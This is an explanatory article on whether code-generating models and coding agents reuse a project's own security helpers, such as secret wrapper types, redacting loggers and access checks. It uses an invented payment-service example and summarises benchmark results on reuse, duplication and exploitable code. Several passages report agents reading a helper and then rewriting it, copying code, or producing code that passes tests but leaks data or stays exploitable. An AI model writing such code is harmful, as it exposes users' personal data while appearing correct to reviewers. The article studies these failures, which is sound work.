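# Whether code-generating models reuse a repository's own safety types and helpers

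## What are a project's own safety types and helpers, and what counts as reusing them?

Programs handle sensitive values such as passwords, card details and customers' email addresses. Many projects keep their own code for protecting these values in the repository, the store that holds a project's source files. For example, a project may have a type that hides a password whenever code prints it, a logging function that strips personal data, or a permission check that every page must run before it shows a patient's record. Programmers who join the team learn about these protections in code review, often after making a mistake. A large language model, a program trained on text and code to continue whatever text it receives, does not go through that process. When someone asks it for a new feature, it may call the project's protection or write common, generic code instead, and the feature will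 usually work either way.

A *helper* is a function or class that a project has written for its own repeated use. A *safeguard* is any code in the repository that enforces or states a security or privacy rule. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition for its benchmark of 145 coding tasks built from real security flaws. Its definition covers both the code that carries out a check and the code that defines what the project allows. A *generic idiom* is a common way of writing something in public code, such as a plain call to the language's standard logger.

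### A small payment service

Suppose a shop runs a payment service in Python. The shop is invented, but its parts are ordinary. One file in its repository holds the safeguards:

```python
class Secret:
    def __init__(self, value: str) -> None:
        self._value = value

    def __repr__(self) -> str:    # what appears when code prints it
        return "[hidden]"

    def reveal(self) -> str:
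        return self._value

def mask_email(address: str) -> str:
    name, domain = address.split("@")
    return name[0] + "***@" + domain

RULES = {"email": mask_email}

def log_event(event: str, **fields: object) -> None:
    safe = {k: RULES[k](str(v)) if k in RULES else v
            for k, v in fields.items()}
    logging.error("%s %s", event, safe)
```

`Secret` is a *wrapper type* that holds a sensitive value and shows a mask when code prints or logs it. The service uses `Secret` to hold each customer's card token, a string that lets anyone who has it charge the card. `log_event` is a *redacting logger*, a logging function that removes or masks sensitive fields before writing. It looks up each field's name in `RULES` and passes any field called `email` to `mask_email`, which turns `ana@example.com` into `a***@example.com`.

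Published libraries have close equivalents of each part. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, has a string type called SecretStr, which Pydantic's *Secrets* shows printing as a row of asterisks until code calls `get_secret_value()`. The same page shows how a project can define its own mask, using a salary that prints as `$****.**`, and this is about as close as the page comes to the shop's email mask. In Rust, the source code in docs.rs' *secrecy 0.10.3* prints `[REDACTED]` in place of the value and requires a call to `expose_secret` to read it. Go's *slog* (2026), the logging package in Go's standard library, has an interface named LogValuer that lets a project define how a type appears in the log, and the documentation gives the example of a token logged as `REDACTED_TOKEN`. Slog also has a hook, ReplaceAttr, that rewrites each field before it is logged, and the documentation lists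 sanitizing personal information among its uses. A Go project would probably do the work of `log_event` in that hook.

Projects also write their own versions, even where a library would do. Rust's *Struct Secret* documents a wrapper type in Cargo, Rust's package manager, that works much like the shop's. Code retrieves the wrapped value by calling the type's `expose` method.

### Four ways to log a failed payment

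Now someone asks a model to log failed payments with enough detail to debug. The new code goes into this function:

```python
def charge(p: Payment) -> str:
    try:
        gateway.charge(p.token.reveal(), p.amount)
    except Declined as err:
        ...                       # the logging goes here
        return "failed"
    return "paid"
```

The call to `reveal()` near the top is legitimate, since the bank's gateway needs the real token. It also puts an example of unwrapping two lines above the gap. Here are four answers a model could give:

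```python
# 1. A plain logger call
logging.error("payment %s failed for %s, token %s: %s",
              p.id, p.email, p.token, err.code)

# 2. Masking written by hand
name, domain = p.email.split("@")
logging.error("payment %s failed for %s***@%s, token %s: %s",
              p.id, name[0], domain, p.token, err.code)

# 3. The project's logger
log_event("payment_failed", id=p.id, email=p.email,
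          token=p.token, reason=err.code)

# 4. The project's logger, given an unwrapped secret
log_event("payment_failed", id=p.id, email=p.email,
          token=p.token.reveal(), reason=err.code)
```

The plain call writes the customer's full address to the log. It does not write the token, because `p.token` is still a `Secret` and prints as `[hidden]` in any logger. A wrapper type keeps working under the generic idiom as long as nobody unwraps it, while a redacting logger protects nothing unless the new code calls it. A model can also fail to reuse the type before any logging happens, by adding a new class with `token: str`. The second and third answers hide both values. The fourth masks the address but prints the token in full, which arguably makes it the worst answer, though it looks like the third at a glance.

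An ordinary functional test feeds in a declined card and checks that the feature works:

```python
def test_declined_card(caplog):
    assert charge(declined) == "failed"
    assert declined.id in caplog.text
    assert "insufficient_funds" in caplog.text
```

All four answers pass. Distinguishing them would require a test that the token and the address are absent from the log, and the request gave no reason to write one. Yu and colleagues call code *correct but exploitable* if it passes every functional test but an exploit against it succeeds. The first and fourth answers fit this description if an attacker can read the logs.

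### What a type checker can and cannot catch

A type checker reads code without running it and reports values that do not fit where the program puts them. With the code above, it accepts all four answers, even the fourth, because Python's standard logger and `log_event` both take values of any type. Go is no stricter here, since it declares slog's `Info` function with arguments of type `any`.

The type checker rejects a wrapped secret where the code expects a string. For example, `mask_email(p.token)` fails because `p.token` is a `Secret`, not a `str`. The quickest way to clear the error is to add `.reveal()`, but that is the wrong fix if the string will be logged.

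The shop could give its logger a narrower signature:

```python
def log_failure(payment_id: str, email: str,
                token: Secret, reason: str) -> None: ...
```

If the fourth answer used this function, the checker would reject it, because `reveal()` returns a plain string and the parameter must be a `Secret`. The checker would still accept the first two answers, because they use a different logger and the signature only restricts calls to the project's own.

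How much the checker can do also depends on how the library builds the type. The secrecy library's type doesn't implement `Display`, the trait Rust requires for ordinary printing, so the compiler rejects code that tries to print a wrapped secret that way. Only debug formatting works, and it masks the secret. The Python type in domdf-python-tools' *secrets* guards against accidental printing, but it is a subclass of `str`, so a checker accepts it anywhere a string is allowed.

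Unwrapping defeats all of these types for the same reason. The mask is part of the wrapper's printing code, and `reveal()` returns an ordinary string with no record of where it came from. `RULES` does not help in the fourth answer either, because nobody added a rule for `token`; the type was supposed to mask it. Robot Framework's *Source code for robot.utils.secret* warns that once test code passes the actual value further, it may end up in a log. Unwrapping does leave a visible call in the code, so a reviewer at the shop can search for `reveal(` and look at each result. docs.rs' *Crate secrecy* lists explicit, easy-to-audit access among the library's goals.

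A mask can also fail when no code unwraps the value. Arcjet's *How do you redact sensitive data from Go logs?*, a software vendor's guide, describes a configuration object that holds its passwords in a masked inner part. If the outer object lacks a LogValue method, Go's JSON encoder ignores the inner part's method and prints the password, and type checking doesn't catch the error.

### How a model comes to see the repository

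A model needs information about `log_event` to use it, and that information can come from two sources. The first is training data, which GitHub's *inline suggestions* describes as a large body of publicly available text and code. Standard loggers are common in such code, but a private company's logger is presumably absent, and a public project's own helper may barely appear. pkg.go.dev's *redact* (2026) documents one such helper for Go, which removes secrets from logs by field name, by pattern and by an explicit marker. The package index lists no other packages that import it, compared with 77,158 that import slog. The gap is enormous, although import counts are only a rough guide to what a model's training data contained.

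The second source is the *context*, meaning the request, files, retrieved code and instructions the model is given before it writes. A model can normally learn about a private helper only from the context, and tools differ in how they fill it.

An autocomplete tool suggests the next lines while a programmer types. Early versions of GitHub's Copilot used only the code before the cursor. GitHub (2023) described adding the code after the cursor and matching pieces from other open files, and found that a very low bar for including a match gave the best suggestions. GitHub's *Understanding Copilot Context* also lists files connected to the current one through imports. In the shop, whether the tool's input includes `log_event` may therefore depend on which tabs the programmer has open.

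*Retrieval* means selecting pieces of the repository to put into the context. Yu and colleagues compare several kinds of retrieval methods. Some look for code that resembles the code around the gap, and others follow imports and dependencies. One drafts an answer and then searches again with the draft. For the shop's task, a search by resemblance could easily return an old refund function that logs the customer's full address, which would give the model the wrong pattern to copy. Such code is an *insecure exemplar*, meaning existing code in the repository that does a similar job without the safeguard and can be exploited in the same way.

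A *coding agent* is a model run in a loop with tools to search, read, edit and execute code, so it gathers much of its own context. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. These systems find code by searching for text, matching file names and parsing files into their structure, and they automatically load certain Markdown files of instructions. None of them searches code by embeddings, numerical representations that let a program match passages by meaning. What an agent finds therefore depends heavily on its search term. An agent that searches the shop's repository for `logging.error` will find every old call to the standard logger, and the line inside `log_event` will look like just another call.

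### Seen, called, applied correctly

Getting from the request to a safe log line takes three steps. The model must have *seen* the safeguard, meaning its context contains the helper, a call to it or a note about it. The new code must have *called* the safeguard, and must have *applied it correctly*, so that the call protects the value or the operation. A call that doesn't, as in the fourth answer, is *misuse*.

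The finished code doesn't show why a model wrote a plain logger call instead of using `log_event`. The model may never have had `log_event` in its context, or it may have had it and written the more common call anyway. These two failures need different remedies. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate them by recording what an agent reads. They count a function as read if the agent opened at least one line of its body, and as reused if the new code directly calls it. Even their best combination of model and agent system missed 24.3% of the repository functions it should have called. They also found agents calling functions whose bodies they had not read in that session, plausibly because earlier code already contained a call to imitate. Seeing a helper therefore has to include seeing a call to it or a note about it, even if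 the agent never opens its body.

Yu and colleagues sort insecure results in a similar way. They label a result *missing* if the context lacked an adequate safeguard, *unused* if the context had one but the code neither called nor replicated it, and *misused* if the code called it but the exploit still worked. One task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. They gave models a context that contained the right permission check and collected 18 attempts, of which 12 were secure. Four others called the check, but only after the program had processed the request.

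Neither benchmark focuses on secret types or redacting loggers. Most of the tasks in Yu and colleagues' set concern memory safety or injection attacks, and Ma and colleagues drew theirs from five Python libraries in areas like scientific computing and data visualization. The three steps apply easily to the shop's logger, but it is much less clear that the rates do.

### Why a working copy is still a loss

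The hand-written masking is harder to classify. Its log line hides the same data as the project's logger, so it would pass a test based on exploits. But it is still a *reimplementation*, new code that repeats a helper's logic instead of calling the helper, and Ma and colleagues' measure counts it as a missed reuse. Their separate count of duplicated logic would miss it, because that count considers only functions that call at least three others outside the language's built-ins, and `mask_email` calls none. Small masking functions are easy to copy, and they contain little that this kind of detector can use.

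Suppose the shop then learns that some customers have a family name as their email domain, so that `a***@kowalczyk.example` identifies a person. Someone changes `mask_email` to hide the domain too. From the next release, every line that goes through `log_event` follows the new rule. The hand-written copy still writes domains to the log, but no test fails, and a search for `mask_email` does not find the copy. Ma and colleagues describe the general problem as fixes that someone must apply twice and copies that diverge unnoticed. This is a concern for masking because faulty redaction is already a separate category among the real defects that Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected in *Towards Secure Logging*.

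One advantage of the copy is that it still masks if a careless edit breaks `mask_email`. But the shop would be relying on a protection it doesn't know it has, and if a customer asks which parts of their email address the logs contain, somebody has to read every logging call.

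## How often do coding models reuse code that a repository already has?

In RepoReuse, the most direct test so far, coding agents called between 49% and 76% of the repository functions that a reference solution to the same task called. Ma and colleagues use this benchmark to measure reuse separately from whether the code works. Its tasks involve ordinary work, such as ordering a chart's categories, rather than secrets or logs. But the agents had to find functions that nobody had named and then decide to call them, as a model must with `log_event` in the shop.

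### How RepoReuse works

Ma and colleagues mapped which functions call which others in their five Python libraries, among them seaborn, which draws statistical charts. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then used the map to collect small groups of related functions from the libraries' undocumented internal code. For each group, the model wrote a task, a set of tests, and a reference solution that calls the functions. The tests' expected results came from running the reference solution, not from the model's predictions.

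Each request is for a new file with three functions and uses about 2,570 characters to describe what they should do. It never names the repository functions to reuse, because the agent could then find them with a simple text search. One seaborn request is for code that centers values within each category of a chart and summarizes the result. It mentions that seaborn has rules for ordering categories, but not which function implements them.

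The tasks come in 75 chains of five. An agent starts each task in a new session with no record of earlier conversations, but the code it wrote for earlier tasks stays in the repository, including any flaws. From the second task onward, the request lists the agent's earlier functions with their signatures and behavior and encourages the agent to reuse them. Without this list, one model's reuse of its own functions fell from 68% to 30%.

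The experiment tests four models in each of two agent systems. Mini-SWE-agent only lets a model run shell commands, while OpenCode gives it separate tools for searching, reading and editing. Each of the eight combinations of model and system attempts 375 tasks, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

Ma and colleagues encouraged reuse by telling agents in every request that relevant modules might already exist and to "find and reuse them where it makes sense". Many real requests would leave this out. But they also made reuse harder by deleting the libraries' own tests, which often show how to call an internal function, and by telling agents not to modify existing files. An agent that found a function that almost fit could not extend it, so it had to work around the function or write its own.

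### The measures on a small example

Suppose the payment shop asks an agent for a weekly summary of declined payments, as the third task in a chain. The reference solution calls six existing functions, the *targets*. Four were in the repository from the start, and the agent wrote the other two during earlier tasks.

| Target | Origin | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
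| `load_payments` | repository | yes | yes |
| `format_amount` | repository | no | yes |
| `log_event` | repository | yes | no |
| `to_local_time` | repository | no | no |
| `group_by_customer` | agent | yes | yes |
| `describe_decline` | agent | yes | no |

The *reuse rate* is the share of targets that the new code calls directly. *Recall* is the share of targets that the agent read during the task. RepoReuse calculates both separately for the repository's functions and the agent's own functions. For the repository's functions, reuse and recall are both 50% (2/4). For the agent's own, reuse is 50% (1/2) and recall is 100% (2/2).

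A better search might have helped the agent reuse `to_local_time`, which it never found, but not `log_event`, which it read but didn't use. The two 50% figures don't distinguish these cases, because the agent also called `format_amount` without opening it, which raises reuse but not recall.

The new code may also count as a reimplementation of `describe_decline`. Ma and colleagues count a reimplementation when new code doesn't call an existing function but does call at least 80% of the functions that function calls, excluding Python's built-ins. If `describe_decline` calls five such functions, the new code would have to call at least four of them to count.

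A chain counts as duplicated from its first reimplementation onward. For example, if one of four chains has its first reimplementation at the second task and another at the fifth, the share of duplicated chains is 0% after the first task, 25% after the second, third and fourth, and 50% after the fifth.

### What the agents found, read and called

The table gives each model's results as a range across the two agent systems.

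| Model | Repository functions reused | Own functions reused | Repository functions read | Tasks where all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 69–76% | 84–86% | 61% | 66–72% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62–63% | 67–71% | 42–53% | 45–49% |
| GLM-5.3 | 55–56% | 72–74% | 47–52% | 44% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 49–51% | 68% | 35–36% | 28–30% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent system. Combinations of model and agent system that viewed more code also tended to read more of the repository targets. Those that viewed at least 900 lines per task read 47% to 61% of the targets, while those that viewed fewer than 700 read 35% to 42%.

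Every combination read at least 98.9% of the agents' own functions but left between 14% and 33% of them uncalled. The agent must therefore have opened nearly all of the uncalled functions in the same session, so failure to find the code explains few of these misses.

DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the model with the highest reuse, left the repository with two versions of the same logic in one seaborn chain. In the fourth task, the agent wrote `center_within_groups`, a function that centers a column of numbers within each group. The fifth request listed the function, and the agent read its full source but then rewrote the grouping and centering from scratch. Its file had 262 lines, while the reference solution needed only 68 because it called the function. The new code passed all ten tests. The agent's choice is partly defensible, since `center_within_groups` returns a dictionary of tuples, which is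 awkward to use in further calculations, and the rules barred the agent from changing the function.

Results were more mixed for the repository's own functions. In the first task of a chain, before agents had added any code of their own, they read 83.6% of these target functions on average and called 64.5%. For each agent, the difference between the two rates is the minimum share of targets that it read but did not call. This ranged from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode to 28 for Qwen3.7-plus in mini-SWE-agent.

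By the fifth task, recall had dropped to 35.4%, but reuse had fallen only to 61.2%. Reuse now exceeded recall by at least 21 points in every combination, presumably because the agents imitated calls in their own earlier code. If so, the first log line an agent writes in the shop could strongly influence later sessions, whether it sets a good example with `log_event` or a bad one with a plain `logging.error`. RepoReuse has no task that tests this.

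Reuse of the agents' own functions fell further, from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. Over the five tasks, the share of chains with a reimplementation rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, while pass rates barely changed.

A steady rate of copying would produce the same rise, because the measure can only go up. If 13.8% of the still-clean chains had their first reimplementation in each task, 52% of chains would contain one by the fifth task (1 − 0.862⁵ ≈ 0.52), slightly more than the actual figure. Half of all chains is still a lot. The agents' falling reuse of their own functions is better evidence that they get worse as a chain goes on, though the later tasks also differ from the earlier ones and have more code to draw on.

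### How much weight the rates can bear

A target is a function that the reference solution calls. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that solution, so an agent that misses a target has departed from one model's design, which isn't always a mistake. The agent might call a different suitable function, or one that calls the target internally. For example, if the shop's `log_failure` passed its values to `log_event`, new code that called `log_failure` would get the masking, but RepoReuse would score `log_event` as missed.

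The rates therefore probably understate sensible reuse, though it is hard to say by how much. Legitimate alternatives are unlikely to explain most of the misses. Ma and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to rewrite the logic of targets they had bypassed than of targets they had called. The models that reused more also tended to pass more tests.

RepoReuse identifies calls by matching names in the parsed code. It doesn't count a function that the agent has redefined under the same name, but other errors seem possible, for example when several classes share a method name like `apply`.

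The measure counts any call to a target function, whatever the code passes to it, which is a more serious problem for safety helpers. The shop's fourth answer passes an unwrapped token to `log_event` and would still get full credit. The measure also covers only functions, so it wouldn't detect whether new code declares a field as `Secret` or as `str`.

*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) introduced an earlier measure of reuse, the dependency invocation rate, for code that a model receives in its context. In RepoReuse, the agent must first find the code. Ma and colleagues call their paper a work in progress and say that the results may not hold for other languages or fields. They also had no human programmers attempt the tasks, so it's unclear whether 76% is poor or about what a competent newcomer to seaborn's internals would manage.

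### Do people reuse more than agents?

Some evidence comes from real projects, mostly from *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests from one Python repository, crewAI. They turned every function into an embedding and recorded, for each pull request, the highest similarity between any new function and any function already in the repository. The average was 0.287 for pull requests by agents and 0.153 for those by people.

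These are similarity scores, so 0.287 does not mean that 29% of the agents' code was redundant. The gap between agents and people is also hard to interpret. A pull request's score tends to rise with the number of functions it adds, because each new function is another chance of a close match. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they score a pull request that adds no functions. If the score is zero, agents could come out higher merely because they add functions more often. The agents' excess was mainly in scores between 0.3 and 0.8, a range that probably includes many functions that are related but could not replace each other.

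In a wider set of Python projects, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments on agents' work showed less anger and disgust than those on people's. They suspect that reviewers overlook the redundancy because the code looks plausible, but a classifier's ratings of the emotion in comments are weak evidence for that.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a more direct measure. A program searched reviewers' comments for the names of existing repository code outside the proposed change. In one such comment, a reviewer noted that the project more commonly used another function. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code. The odds of a comment doing so rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the project's number of code files, perhaps because a contributor to a large project has more existing code to miss.

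Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar association with size, and Farrag found no robust difference specific to agents. This weakens the case that agents are unusually bad at reuse but doesn't settle it. The program misses many references, and a comment about existing code may concern a convention or where a file belongs. A reviewer who has forgotten that a helper exists won't mention it. Many of the agents' pull requests also came from the accounts of developers who often work in the repository and may have guided the agent or fixed its code before anyone else saw it.

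Treating agents as one group may hide much of the variation between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people in the same repositories. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from the people. The results on RepoReuse fit that pattern, with the best and worst models in OpenCode 25 points apart.

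In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found rather small differences between AI and human code on more than 50 measures of the code itself. They identified AI-generated code through comments in which programmers credit a tool, then matched each piece with older human-written code of similar length from the same repository. Most of the credited tools are general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, so programmers may have copied much of this code from a chat window and decided where to put it. Mao and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because developers used the tools carefully. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it chooses its own files and helpers.

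### Duplication over time

The largest analysis, by the companies GitClear and GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication, which the companies define as five or more consecutive repeated lines, rose by 81% compared with the time before AI tools were common.

LeadDev also reports a 70% fall in reuse, but that figure measures how often programmers move or rework existing code, and calling a helper such as `log_event` does neither. The number of calls to other functions in new commits is a closer measure of helper reuse. It fell by 35%, although the count presumably includes calls to outside libraries as well as a project's own helpers.

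None of these changes has a demonstrated cause. By the companies' own count, a quarter of commits are AI-assisted. If the other commits kept their old rate of duplication, and all commits were about the same size, the AI-assisted ones would have to duplicate code at about 4.2 times the old rate to produce an 81% rise ((1.81 − 0.75) / 0.25 ≈ 4.2). That is possible, especially if AI-assisted commits are larger or the count misses some of them. But the mix of programmers and projects may also have changed, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of AI.

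The companies also have a commercial interest in this research. An earlier report, GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, offers people who run development teams help from GitClear and GitKraken in producing the same data for their own teams. GitClear's chief executive wrote the 2026 report, although he also told LeadDev that he was encouraged to see duplication rising more slowly.

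In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. The agent starts from an empty directory and extends its own program at every stage, so no human contributes code. At each stage, the researchers measured the share of lines that were duplicated or matched one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. This share rose during 75.5% of the runs. Most of the growth came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%.

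Unlike in RepoReuse, the agents here could edit anything, so they could have extended an old function instead of copying it. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes an example from an earlier version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 was building a simulator for logic circuits and had written a 65-line function, `parse_literal`, that reads numbers and rejects the value X, which stands for "unknown". The next stage required the program to accept X. The agent wrote a 75-line near-copy of the function, although adding one parameter to the original would have been enough. It added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining stages and never merged the two functions.

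These agents could reuse only code they had written, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would find and call a helper that someone else wrote.

The benchmark's comparison with people is less convincing. In 473 open-source Python repositories, an average of 19% of lines were duplicated or wasteful, compared with 44% in the agents' code. The repositories ranged from hobby projects to major frameworks, and the average stayed between 18% and 21% at every level of popularity. But the agents were adding one new feature after another, and their prompt asked them only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies, so nothing encouraged them to tidy up. Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that agents' code gets worse about seven times as fast as people's, but they measure agents per stage, which adds a whole feature, and people per sampled commit, which may only fix a typo.

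They also told three models which bad habits to avoid. This instruction cut the share of wasteful or duplicated code by 28% to 36%, but the average share still grew at about the same pace from stage to stage. Two of the three models also solved fewer stages completely when given the instruction.

### From ordinary functions to safety helpers

The gap between reading a function and calling it appeared in every model tested and in both agent systems, so it probably extends to safety helpers. For the shop, a session record showing that the agent opened the file with `log_event` is therefore poor evidence that the new code calls `log_event`.

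The RepoReuse rates are harder to apply to a redacting logger. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to write tasks whose correct answers depend on details inside the targets, such as the order in which a function returns its results. An agent that calls the target gets these details right and is more likely to pass the tests. Calling `log_event` doesn't improve an agent's chances in the shop's test for declined cards, because all four answers pass. The helper is also easier to skip, since `logging.error` is a single familiar line, while an agent that ignored seaborn's functions had to write the logic itself. Both differences suggest that agents would reuse a redacting logger less often than they reused the targets in RepoReuse.

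The opposite could also be true, because RepoReuse drew its targets from undocumented internal code, while a project's logger may appear in dozens of files and has a name that a search for "log" will find. An agent in the shop could copy a correct call from almost any recent feature. But if half the repository's old code still uses the standard logger, the agent could just as easily copy a wrong call.

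The duplication studies are even less relevant to the shop's problem. They can detect some hand-written copies of a helper, but the plain logger call in the first answer isn't a copy, so it wouldn't count as a reimplementation in RepoReuse or add a repeated block of five lines to GitClear's total. A project could do well on both measures and still log customers' email addresses.

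## Do models use a project's own security checks?

Models write secure code about twice as often when shown the project's own security checks, but about three in four attempts still fail. The best evidence comes from CASE-BENCH, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from real security flaws. Unlike RepoReuse, CASE-BENCH tests the finished code with attacks, so code that calls a security check but remains vulnerable counts as a failure.

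### How CASE-BENCH works

Yu and colleagues narrowed 1,236 published vulnerabilities to 144 and used them to create 145 tasks from 51 projects in seven languages. Of these tasks, 65 involve memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Another 42 involve injection, where a program runs an attacker's input as a command or query, and 25 involve access control, which determines who may do what.

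For each task, experts took the project from just before its developers fixed the flaw and cut out the code that the fix would change, leaving a median gap of 10 lines. The model receives the file with the gap and a description of what the missing code should do. In some experiments, it also receives other code from the repository. The description never mentions an attack or a defense.

One task, from the image library libjpeg-turbo, is to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF. The task description doesn't mention that the dimensions could be zero, which would make the program divide by zero. The library's other image readers reject such files. When GPT-5.4 had one of those readers in its context, it reproduced the check and its code was secure in every run. With each of four other selections of code, none of which contained the check, its code passed the functional tests in every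 run but failed on a GIF with zero width.

Each attempt has one of four outcomes:

- *Unbuildable*: the project doesn't build with the new code.
- *Incorrect*: the project builds, but a functional test fails.
- *Correct but exploitable*: all functional tests pass, and the exploit works.
- *Secure*: all functional tests pass, and the exploit has no effect.

The functional tests matter for security too, because code that refuses every request would resist any attack. Yu and colleagues wrote such code for every task to check that it failed, and strengthened the tests for the six tasks where it passed. They also asked a reviewer who hadn't seen the developers' fix to write a secure solution for each task. These solutions passed in 143 of the 145 tasks, so the benchmark mostly accepts solutions that differ from the developers' fix.

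An attempt counts as secure if it resists one particular exploit. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, and these broke 7.3% of the attempts that had resisted the original, so the secure rates are slightly too high.

Experts also sorted the tasks by how much a secure solution depends on the repository. The table's last column shows how much the secure rate rose when the experts supplied the right code.

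| Level | What a secure solution needs | Tasks | Gain from expert-supplied code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The language's generic built-ins | 41 | 3.8 points |
| 2 | A function from the project | 67 | 14.8 points |
| 3 | A rule specific to the repository | 37 | 17.0 points |

The shop's logging task would probably fall between levels 2 and 3. `log_event` is a project function, but masking customers' email addresses in logs is the shop's own rule, and other companies log them in full.

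### What models write with and without the safeguards

Six models attempted each task three times. Given only the target file, they produced code that passed the functional tests in 56.9% of attempts and secure code in 12.6%, so more than three quarters of the working code was exploitable. On access control, 2.0% of attempts were secure, or about nine of 450.

The experts judged that the description and the target file were enough to work out the security requirement in only 38 tasks. In 99 others, a programmer would also need code from elsewhere in the repository, and in the last eight even that code wasn't enough. In most tasks, then, the baseline measures what a model does by default without being shown the requirement. A new employee given the same file and description might also do badly.

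Yu and colleagues then gave the models a *reference context*, which contained the safeguards that the experts had marked and the code that connects untrusted input to the operation at risk. The secure rate rose by 12.2 percentage points to 24.8%. It rose from 2.0% to 17.6% for access control, from 13.4% to 28.0% for injection and from 16.2% to 26.2% for memory safety.

The gain is small at levels where a generic check is enough and large where the answer depends on the repository, as one would expect if the models were using the project's code. Security-themed code from an unrelated project changed the secure rate by only 0.3 points, so a general reminder of security doesn't explain the gain.

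Still, 37.5% of the attempts with the reference context were correct but exploitable, and a similar share didn't build or failed the functional tests. The experts had found the relevant code for that context and left out nearly everything else, which no ordinary tool does for a programmer.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

The reference context also shows the model where untrusted data goes, so its 12.2 points can't all be credited to the safeguards. To separate the two effects, Yu and colleagues removed one kind of safeguard at a time and left the rest of the context unchanged. They tested three of the six models this way.

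Removing the safe function, project code that does the risky operation safely, lowered the secure rate by 8.1 points. Removing the validators, which check input, lowered it by 6.7 points, and removing the policy, which defines what the project allows, lowered it by 5.2. Removing what Yu and colleagues call the caller contract, presumably the code that shows what callers rely on, had the smallest effect, a drop of 3.9 points. In the shop's code, `log_event` would be the safe function and `RULES` the policy.

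Removing code also shortens the context and moves the later code up, and either change could affect a model. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the removals but replaced the removed code with irrelevant code of the same length. The losses were almost the same, between 3.6 and 7.7 points, so the likely cause is the missing content of the safeguards.

The effect extends beyond security to whether the code works. Between 56% and 62% of the lost secure results became correct but exploitable, and the others stopped working. That makes sense, because a safe function is also an example of how to do the job. A model can probably learn less about the feature from a redacting logger than from many of these functions, since an agent in the shop that has never seen `log_event` might still write working code to log the failed payment.

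On access-control tasks, removing only the policy lowered scores by 11.3 points, about twice the average drop from removing it. A model can infer from other projects that an array index needs a bounds check, but those projects provide much less evidence about which staff at a particular clinic may edit a record.

Yu and colleagues also took the context from the best ordinary retrieval method and added the safeguards it lacked, which raised the secure rate by 5.9 points.

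### Why better context produces more unused safeguards

Yu and colleagues labeled 21,945 correct but exploitable attempts by what went wrong. Besides *missing*, *unused* and *misused*, they used the label *imitated* for code that closely resembles an insecure example in the context. The table compares eleven methods that choose context for functionality with two that choose it for security. It shows how many out of every 100 attempts, whatever their outcome, received each label. An attempt can have several labels.

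| Label | Context chosen for functionality | Context chosen for security |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Unused | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Misused | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Imitated | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Generic defense left out (level 1) | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Other | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| **All correct but exploitable attempts** | **44.9** | **42.6** |

With context chosen for security, fewer attempts lacked a safeguard, but unused and misused safeguards together roughly doubled, from 10.7 to 21.3. Part of this rise follows from the definitions, because a model can only leave a safeguard unused if it is in the model's context.

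For example, suppose `log_event` is in the context for 20 of 100 attempts in the shop, and the model uses it in half of those. That gives 80 missing cases and 10 unused ones. If a better search puts `log_event` in the context for 60 attempts and the model still uses it in half of them, there are 40 missing cases and 30 unused ones. Unused cases and secure logging have both tripled, from 10 attempts to 30, although the model uses the logger at the same rate when it is in the context.

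The real improvement was much smaller than in this example. Exploitable attempts fell from 44.9 to 42.6 per 100, so many of the attempts that no longer lacked a safeguard seem to have failed at the next step. Yu and colleagues found the same shift when they compared two contexts for the same model on the same task. The most common label changed from *missing* to a failure of use in 29% of these comparisons, and the reverse happened in 5%.

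A program assigned the labels, and they agreed well with the labels two authors assigned by hand to 200 attempts. *Imitated* was the least reliable label, and about 28% of its uses were wrong. The labels also don't show why a model wrote the code it did. If a model ignored the safeguard and wrote something that looks like an old insecure function, it may have copied that function or arrived at the same common code independently.

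Some attempts failed even though the new code had a check. In 51 tasks, the developers' fix had also changed other files, and those files stayed vulnerable in the experiment. Of the exploitable attempts on these tasks, 14% checked the data in the gap but relied on an unchecked value from one of the other files. The same could happen in the shop if `charge` logged through `log_event` while an older function it called wrote the raw email address to the log.

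CASE-BENCH does not count a safeguard as *unused* if the model replicates it, so GPT-5.4's copied check for zero dimensions counts as use. CASE-BENCH's secure rates therefore include reimplementations, unlike the reuse rates in RepoReuse.

### What coding agents see and use

An agent can look for the safeguards itself. Yu and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.5, and SWE-agent with GPT-5.4. They ran each combination three times on every task, for a total of 1,305 runs. The agents could explore and run the whole repository but edit only the gap.

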